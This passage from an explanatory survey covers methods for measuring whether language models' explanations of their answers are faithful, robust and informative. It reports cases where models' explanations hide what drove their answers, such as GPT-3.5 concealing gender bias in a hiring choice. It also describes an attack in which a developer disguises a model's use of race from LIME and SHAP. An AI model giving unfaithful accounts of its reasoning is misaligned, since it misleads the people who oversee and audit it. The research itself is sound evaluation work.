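The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

CCT = corr(TVD, M), where M = 1 if it mentions the word and 0 otherwise

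Explanations score high only if they mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. A model that copies its input gets no credit, because M is always 1.

The two tests can rank explanations very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and then explained:

| Data set | Omitted the word after a changed answer | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
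| ECQA | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 70% | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations look best on the insertion test and worst on the CCT. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

But the same researchers found in a follow-up on 75 models that the correlation has its own bias. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed. This version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT, but its value depends heavily on how many of the insertions matter. Later work used this same correlation between influence and mention to train models to explain themselves.

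The correlation can rank two models differently depending on how often insertions change their answers. Suppose one model writes long explanations that mention 80% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't, while a second writes short ones that mention 40% and 2%. If half of the insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.60 for the first model and 0.47 for the second. If only 1.4% do, as with one large model on ComVE, the correlations fall to 0.17 and 0.28, so the second model scores higher even though both models mention words at the same rates as before.

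Siegel and colleagues propose an alternative, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned at each length, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means that whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to its influence, and 1 is a perfect score. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. But all the tasks involved ordinary common sense, where a model has little reason to conceal how it decided, so the results may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the real reason.

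### Are the altered inputs too unnatural?

Inserting random adjectives and adverbs often produces strange sentences. In the 2024 study, a language model flagged insertions that made no sense, and Siegel and colleagues kept the most natural 20%. In 2025, they found that many of the top 20% were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%.

One insertion that passed the stricter filter changed "building" to "greyish building" in a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered the building. Qwen2.5 72B had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Before the insertion, it gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he might be sweeping inside a building. Afterwards, it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implied he was outdoors. It cited the sweeping to support both answers and never mentioned "greyish".

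That explanation is misleading even if the insertion was odd. But odd insertions are a poor guide to how often explanations fail on ordinary questions, and testing with them may also penalise a model for its vocabulary. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that T5's explanations left out random words more often than the editor's words because the random words were rare in the data. A model that learned to explain from human-written sentences may rarely write "exultantly", even when the word affected its answer.

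*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) addresses the first problem by having a GPT model choose words that fit the sentence. This makes the inputs more natural, but the changes are still limited to single adjectives and adverbs.

Checking for a particular word is also a crude test of an explanation. In one of the 2024 examples, the inserted word was "joyous", and Llama 2 70B explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The test counts this explanation as faithful because it contains the word, even though the logic is bad. It would also miss a synonym such as "happy". Atanasova and colleagues found no such paraphrases when they checked 800 of T5's explanations by hand, but more fluent models may well use them.

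*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the more basic objection that many tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations match its internal process. This seems right. The tests can catch an explanation that omits an influential word, but even if an explanation mentions the word, it may not describe how the word had its effect.

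### Changing a concept instead of a word

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as an applicant's age, rather than to single words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore change one concept at a time. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

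The method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, suggests other plausible values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
2. The task model answers every version several times. The causal effect (CE) of a concept C on question *x* is the average distance between the answer probabilities after and before the change:

   CE(x, C) = average over new values of D_KL(P(Y | changed x) ‖ P(Y | x))

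3. The second model reads the explanations. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of them, across the original and changed questions, that present the concept as a reason.
4. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

   F(x) = corr(CE, EE)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. For the gender swap, it is

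0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42 nats

The explanation-implied effect is 0 for gender and, averaged over the two versions, 0.67 for age and 0.84 for traits and skills. If changing age had an effect of 0.05 and changing traits and skills had an effect of 0.10 (both invented), F would be −0.95, because the explanations would emphasise the concepts that had the least effect.

A correlation based on three concepts is very unreliable, and repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole data set, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. For example, if gender strongly affects the answers to many hiring questions, the model's estimate of its effect on the next one will be larger, though the effect may be in the other direction.

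The method was applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Findings like these are more useful than a single score because they show a developer what to fix.

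The rewritten questions read more naturally than those with random insertions, but the method assumes that one concept can change while the rest stay fixed. A reader may infer 30 years of experience from an age of 54, so changing the age also changes the implied experience. If only experience affected the model's answer, an explanation that mentioned experience and not age would be accurate but could still lose points. NSG avoids invented combinations by using real records, but these rarely differ in exactly one concept.

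The correlation also doesn't measure the absolute rate at which explanations mention each concept. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and explanations mentioned them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, F would be a perfect 1 even though nearly every explanation would omit all three.

### Recommendations from altered histories

Some tests measure only how much the explanation's text changed, without looking for a particular word or concept. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four language models that explained why an online shop recommended a product. The explanations drew on each customer's history, which Zhang and colleagues altered in five ways: adding random items, shuffling the order, adding items from categories the customer rarely used, replacing some items with ones from other categories, or deleting details such as ratings. Each alteration had five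 levels of severity, so testing 20 artificial customers produced 500 pairs of explanations per model.

The robustness score is a weighted average of four similarities, where 1 means no change:

| Component | What it compares | Average | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | Word counts, by cosine | 0.603 | 0.638 |
| Keyword stability | Share of all keywords that appear in both | 0.480 | 0.512 |
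| Structural consistency | Short sequences of words | 0.378 | 0.405 |
| Length stability | Length | 0.714 | 0.742 |
| **Overall** | | **0.509** | **0.532** |

Llama 3.1 70B had the best overall score, and the two smallest models, with seven and eight billion parameters, both scored 0.492. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are about 8% more robust.

The overall scores are hard to rely on because Zhang and colleagues don't give the weights, and no fixed set of weights fits all the results. For Qwen2.5 7B, shuffling the histories gave lower scores on all four components than adding random items did, but a higher overall score (0.500 compared with 0.484). The name "semantic similarity" is also misleading, because the measure compares word counts and would rate the sentence about cold feeding microbes as a close match.

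A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't report how similar the explanations are when the history stays the same. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much the altered histories matter, because a language model can word an explanation differently each time. The average similarity score fell only from 0.533 at the mildest level of alteration to 0.524 at the most severe. If the alterations caused most of the differences, the score would probably have fallen further. Much of the gap between these scores and 1 may therefore come from ordinary variation in wording.

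A changed explanation also probably isn't a fault here. One explanation referred to a customer's "recent trend toward summer clothing and accessories". After the customer's history was shuffled, the explanation referred to overall fashion preferences instead. This was an improvement, because the history no longer supported a claim about a recent trend. At the highest severity, up to half of the items came from other categories, so an unchanged explanation might have become false. Zhang and colleagues accept that scores around 0.50 aren't a failure, since explanations should respond when a customer's preferences really change.

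Another case is harder to judge. After some sports items appeared in a beauty shopper's history, the explanation for a skincare product added her "active lifestyle preferences". That reason is right if the shop's software used the sports items to choose the product, and invented if it didn't. The experiment can't show which is true, because the product stayed fixed and the language models only had to justify it. An evaluator would have to run the recommendation software on both histories and see whether its ranking of the product changed.

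### What noise does to REV

Chen and colleagues also altered T5's inputs by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ²) to the word representations in ECQA questions. They did this to test how scores from REV and other metrics change when answers and rationales get worse. The experiment doesn't measure explanation sensitivity, because no metric compared the new rationale with the original one. A noisy representation also doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, so nobody can tell whether the meaning of the question changed.

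When T5 explained before answering, REV and RQ followed similar trends as the noise increased. LAS changed less, whether the explanation or the answer came first. Chen and colleagues attribute this to LAS's simulator being trained on T5's answers and explanations, which let it still link the two after both had deteriorated.

When T5 answered first, REV held up until σ² exceeded about 20. One question asked what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day, and the correct answer was "get tired":

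| σ² | Answer | Rationale, in brief | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Get tired | Housework all day is likely to make you tired | 1.36 |
| 15 | Backache | Backache is a condition of being tired, and housework is tiring | 1.29 |
| 20 | Boredom | Bored people get bored easily | 0.72 |
| 25 | Backache | Backache stops people from moving in a straight line | 1.33 |
| 30 | Incoherent text | None | 0 |

REV can stay high because the rationale only has to support the answer T5 gave. If T5 has answered "backache", it can write a rationale that fits "backache". RQ, by contrast, increasingly reflected the wrong answers.

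When T5 wrote its rationale before choosing an answer, the answer could fail to follow from the rationale. Another question was what happens to people who don't pay attention while bathing. At a σ² of 20, T5 wrote that bathing is a process of washing and rinsing, then answered "reading newspaper", and REV fell to −0.15.

An explanation can therefore change while its REV score stays nearly the same. In the housework example, the scores at σ² values of 0 and 25 differ by only 0.03, although both the answer and the reason changed. A developer using REV to monitor a model's explanations would also have to record the model's answers to notice the change.

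## Can the measures be trusted, and can they be combined?

REV can stay at about 1.3 while both the answer and the reason change, and the score alone doesn't show whether that is a strength or a defect. Researchers therefore test the measures themselves on explanations whose quality they know from other evidence. They spoil explanations on purpose, build models whose reasons are known, or ask people to judge explanations. A few measures can be ruled out without an experiment. Dembinsky and colleagues left four measures out of their classification because those measures were conceptually flawed or matched none of the desiderata.

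### Explanations made bad on purpose

A program that writes explanations without seeing the question should produce poor ones, and a measure of faithfulness should give them low scores. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues used this idea to compare their measure, FTC, with older ones. The task model judged whether a photograph implied a sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

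FTC turns each explanation into a new question for the task model. Suppose the model judges that a photograph implies "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation is "The dog is an animal". FTC changes the sentence to "The animal is barking at the girl" and checks whether the model still judges that the photograph implies it. The score falls as the model's answer moves away from the one the explanation implies. It has a maximum of 1 and no minimum.

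A separate model wrote the explanations. It normally received the photograph, the sentence and the task model's answer, but in the spoiled versions it received only one of the three:

| What the explanation writer received | FTC | LAS | Noise test | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.126 | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.245 | 0.888 |
| Sentence only | −0.200 | −0.035 | 0.561 | 0.233 | 0.885 |
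| Photograph only | −0.055 | −0.063 | 0.298 | 0.120 | 0.869 |
| Answer only | −0.245 | 0.068 | 0.630 | 0.097 | 0.865 |

The noise test, from Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, checks whether answers and rationales are similarly robust to noise. METEOR and BERTScore compare an explanation's text with a human-written explanation.

LAS is unreliable because it gives higher scores to explanations whose writer saw neither the photograph nor the sentence. Label leakage is probably the cause. In these data, a phrase like "A is not B" usually accompanies a contradiction, so a simulator can guess the label from the phrasing.

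The complete version ranks first on all the other measures, but this is little evidence that they measure faithfulness. It ranks first even on METEOR and BERTScore, which can't measure faithfulness because they don't use the task model. Sia and colleagues also acknowledge that having all three inputs doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

In a second test, FTC was better than LAS at distinguishing cases where the model and human annotators agreed about a new sentence from cases where they disagreed. But the annotators' task closely resembled the way FTC works. Sia and colleagues also excluded examples where most annotators disagreed with the answer that logic required, and report negative results when those examples are included.

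Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, start from the other end, with an explanation that should get the highest possible score. They test measures based on simulator accuracy, the family that includes RQ and LAS, and take the task model's own answer as the ideal explanation. A good measure has to meet three requirements:

1. The bare answer, such as "refrigerator", scores higher than any other explanation.
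2. Rewording it as "fridge" barely changes the score, while replacing it with "cupboard" changes the score a lot.
3. The score of the bare answer doesn't depend on how good the task model is.

For the third requirement, Chan and colleagues trained task models of three sizes, on 10% to 100% of the data, and with up to half of the labels corrupted. They also compared correct and incorrect answers.

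No existing measure met all three requirements. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' earlier training on other text, which makes it hard to separate what the explanation contributes from what the simulator had already learned. The shortcuts that Poché and colleagues found have a similar cause. A version whose simulators had no such training performed 41.7% better on the first requirement and 42.9% better on the third.

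But under the first requirement, the ideal rationale is one that leaks the label. RORA tries to discount leaks, so it should fail this requirement. The requirement also implies that "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms" should score below "refrigerator". A simulator without earlier training can easily learn to copy an answer, but it has probably learned nothing about microbes. Chan and colleagues present FRAME as a test of whether measures detect consistency between a rationale and an answer, and they discuss the limits of that property. A measure could therefore pass FRAME and still be useless for finding informative explanations.

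### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can also set up a task where they can calculate the correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The true importance of a part is the fall in the model's output when that part disappears:

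g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

A program draws the bird without wings, and the training data include birds with missing parts. Cutting the wings out of a real photograph would instead leave a hole that might confuse the model. The answer key describes what the model responds to, so it is valid even if the model makes many mistakes.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the method to silhouettes of the birds, to time series that trace a bird's outline, and to tables with three numerical features. They then compared nine attribution methods with the answer key, not all of them on every kind of data. Their main score, SIM, measures the overlap between two sets of importances, and 1 is a perfect match:

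| Data | Best method | SIM | Worst method | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | LIME | 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE | 0.522 | KernelSHAP | 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient | 0.980 | LIME | 0.560 |

This experiment tests explanation methods, but the same answer key could test a measure. One would score the methods with the measure and check whether their ranking matched the ranking based on the key. The result would still depend on how one compared attributions with the key. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest SIM but the highest score (0.932) on a second comparison, which measures whether relevant areas receive more importance than randomly chosen ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.510 on that comparison, where random importances would score 0.5.

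The gradient's near-perfect score on tables may be partly built in. For tables, the key records what happens when a feature falls by one step out of 100, and for such a small change the gradient is almost the right answer by definition. A larger change can give a different key. The correct label in this task depends on whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. Take an input of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.0013, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0028, so x₂ looks twice as important. Setting them to zero reduces the sum by 0.49 and 0.18, so x₁ looks almost three times as important. A synthetic task therefore gives the correct answer to one question about the model, and a method designed for another question will look worse than it is.

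### Catching a disguised model

Two models can make nearly the same predictions in different ways. Researchers call a group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, and an explanation ought to help tell its members apart. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a measure called AXE for this purpose. For each record it takes three steps:

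1. Keep only the features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real records that are most similar on those features, and look up the model's predictions for them.
3. Check whether these predictions point to the model's actual prediction for the first record.

The AXE score is the share of records for which the features an explanation marks as important are enough to predict the model's output. AXE doesn't create altered inputs. LIME, SHAP and many measures of faithfulness do rely on such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, a model uses race or gender to decide on real records but uses a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation names the foil.

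Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack on one data set about credit and two about criminal justice. They wrote one set of explanations that correctly named the protected feature and others that named a foil, then checked which explanations each measure rated better for ten disguised models. A measure that perturbs the features an explanation marks as unimportant failed to rate the correct explanations better for seven models. One that perturbs the important features failed for three, and AXE failed for none. For one credit model, AXE gave the correct explanations a score of 1.00 and the false ones 0.68.

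The test suits AXE well because each model used a single feature, and that feature alone was enough to recover the predictions. AXE's designers ran the test themselves, and only on tabular data.

AXE also has a more basic limit, because it uses only the records, the model's predictions and the explanations. If two models make identical predictions on every record, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Suppose one lender's model uses gender and another's uses a job title that only men in the data hold. AXE would score "gender" and "job title" equally for each model, although each explanation is true of only one of them.

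### Agreement with people

Human judgment is the usual check when no answer key exists, but people can't observe a model's computation, so their ratings are better evidence about some properties than others. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examines what influences people's choices between two answers with reasoning. It uses 1,367 math and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller collection.

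Three language models rated each response on 12 attributes, including faithfulness, informativeness, plausibility and correctness. Three of the researchers also rated a sample. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict people's choices from the ratings and used SHAP to find the five most influential attributes. Doing this for each of the four sources of ratings on two collections produced eight lists.

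Correctness was on all eight lists, and plausibility and completeness also ranked high. Informativeness was on seven, but on two of those it made people less likely to choose a response. Faithfulness was on only one list. So if a measure agrees with human preferences, that is some evidence that it tracks correctness, but hardly any that it tracks faithfulness.

These lists also have weaknesses. The responses contained answers as well as reasons, so people may have chosen the response with the right answer and ignored the reasoning. Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the three human raters agreed with one another. If a judge gives similar ratings for plausibility and correctness, SHAP has little basis for dividing the credit between them.

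A narrower question gives better evidence, such as how much new information a rationale adds, which Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers rated.

### When the procedure determines the score

A measure can't be valid if its scores change whenever someone repeats the evaluation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for explanations that, unlike those discussed so far, describe a feature inside a model, meaning a recurring pattern of internal activity, rather than a single prediction. A tool called a sparse autoencoder finds the features. One language model then describes each feature in words, for example as "references to cooking", and another scores the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active.

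Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the design and four choices that should matter less: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They did this for two language models and four scoring methods.

In every combination, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did. The design never accounted for more than 11%. For one scoring method on the smaller language model, the random draw alone accounted for 59%.

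They also calculated how much of the variation reflects lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the evaluation is repeated, and van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. With new random draws, no scoring method had an ICC above 0.35. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. This instability was not visible in the average scores. On the smaller model, for example, the most stable method's average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections.

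Some of the variation may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But this can't explain the differences between random samples from the same collection. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scoring model throughout. They also studied only whether scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing.

Explanations of single predictions may be more or less stable than this. Evaluators can easily check by scoring them again with new samples and seeing whether the same explanations rank highest.

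### Combining explanations

Suppose that several measures have passed suitable tests. A developer still has to decide what to do when one measure favours one explanation and another favours a different one. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, approach this by combining the explanations themselves. They judge feature attributions by three criteria:

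- **Sensitivity** is Max Sensitivity, or an average version of it, calculated only from nearby data points with the same model output.
- **Faithfulness** is a correlation. For many sets of features, it compares the sum of their attributions with the fall in the output when those features take baseline values.
- **Complexity** is the entropy of the attribution. If Pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs, complexity is −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ.

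An attribution that puts all its weight on one feature has a complexity of 0. An attribution of (3, 1) gives the two features shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its complexity is 0.56. An even split between two features has a complexity of 0.69, the maximum for two features.

The simplest way to combine two methods is to average their attributions. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of the result is no higher than the average of the two methods' sensitivities. They also claim that the combination is at most as sensitive as either method alone, which doesn't follow. If one method always returns the same attribution and the other varies, their average varies too, so it is more sensitive than the first.

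Averaging can also make an explanation more complex. One method might return (−1, 0) and another (0, 1), each with a complexity of 0. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum complexity. Bhatt and colleagues therefore start from each original attribution and move towards the average only while complexity keeps falling. To reduce sensitivity, they combine the Shapley values of an input's nearest neighbours. Like SmoothGrad, this makes explanations steadier, but a loan applicant's explanation then partly describes other applicants.

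Each procedure improves one criterion at a time. Bhatt and colleagues say faithfulness is hard to define and even harder to aggregate, and they don't combine the three criteria into one score. Their methods also require numbers, so the methods can't merge written explanations such as "Cold slows the microbes" and "The word 'fresh' triggered the answer".

### Combining scores

Scores are easier to combine than sentences, so the table below combines scores for the four explanations of why the model answered "refrigerator". All the numbers are illustrative. Each stability score measures a procedure that produces explanations of that kind. The procedure is tested on rewordings of the input that keep the word "fresh", so the model's answer and its cause stay the same.

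| Explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness about the answer | Factuality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: restates the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B: cold slows microbes | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C: no oxygen | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D: the word "fresh" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Someone learning about food might give informativeness a weight of 0.5, factuality 0.3, and faithfulness and stability 0.1 each. An auditor might give faithfulness 0.6, stability 0.2, and the other two 0.1 each.

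| Explanation | Equal weights | Learner's weights | Auditor's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, but B ranks above D under the first and below it under the second. If a developer published only one of these columns, the ranking would reflect a judgment about whose needs matter.

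With equal weights, the false explanation C gets the same score as A, which is true but empty. With the learner's weights, C comes second because its high informativeness makes up for its being false. Giving factuality the learner's weight for informativeness, and vice versa, would put C last, at 0.36. But D would then score 0.70 and A 0.58, although the learner learns nothing about storing mushrooms from either.

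Real measures also differ in scale. REV has no lower limit, while a factuality score lies between 0 and 1. An evaluator has to rescale the scores before combining them, and the choice of scale changes how much each measure counts in the result, even if the stated weights stay the same.

A weighted sum is useful because it always produces a ranking. A program that selects the best of 1,000 generated explanations needs a ranking, and so does a training procedure that rewards good explanations. A weighted sum makes sense when a gain on one property compensates for a loss on another, such as when a slightly less informative explanation is much more stable.

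Minimum thresholds prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a failure on another. The learner could require a factuality of at least 0.9 and an informativeness of at least 0.5, which only B meets. The auditor could require at least 0.8 for both faithfulness and stability, which only D meets. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes this approach to reliability, holding that an explanation should satisfy all four of the paper's axioms.

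Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and the more tests there are, the more good explanations will fail one by mistake. Requiring a high score on all four properties would also reject all four explanations in the table. That might be useful, because the developer would then have a reason to write a better one, such as "The word 'fresh' triggered the answer, but a refrigerator is a good choice because cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms."

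A profile reports the scores separately, as in the first table, so readers can apply their own priorities and see that C is false. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency on MT-Bench, although GPT-4 is generally the stronger model. A single ranking can hide such differences. With a profile, however, readers still have to make the decision themselves, and a developer can still advertise only the best column. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting measures, addresses this by asking authors to state which property takes priority for the intended use when measures disagree, and why.

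For published research, a profile of separate scores is the best choice, because readers can calculate a weighted sum from it but can't recover the scores from the sum. Someone choosing between explanations should apply thresholds first, at least for factuality when the explanation is meant to teach, and use weights only to rank the explanations that pass.

### What an evaluation report should state

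Two scores with the same name are comparable only if the evaluators made the same choices, or if readers can see how the choices differed. A report should therefore state:

- **The recipient:** who the explanation is for, and what they already have, such as the question, the answer or a source document.
- **The baseline:** what the score is measured against, such as the bare question, a vacuous rationale or another model's explanation.
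- **The perturbations:** what changed in the input, by how much and in how many samples, and whether the model's answer stayed the same.
- **The evidence source:** which documents the evaluator checked claims against and when, and whether an unsupported claim counts as false.
- **The evaluator model:** its name and version, its instructions, any training it received for the task, and whether it also wrote the explanations.
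- **The uncertainty:** how much the scores and rankings varied across repeated runs, and what differed between the runs. Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors who used only one random draw to acknowledge this as a limitation.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* also has a field for gaming risk, which describes how a method could score high without improving the property being measured. For a factuality score, the entry might be "adding true but irrelevant claims".

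These details can fit into one sentence, as in this example with invented numbers: "For a reader who has only the vacuous rationale, explanation B adds 0.29 nats of information about the answer, as estimated with T5 Large, with a range of 0.21 to 0.36 over ten training runs." Without the details, "Explanation B scored 0.29" can't be compared with anything.
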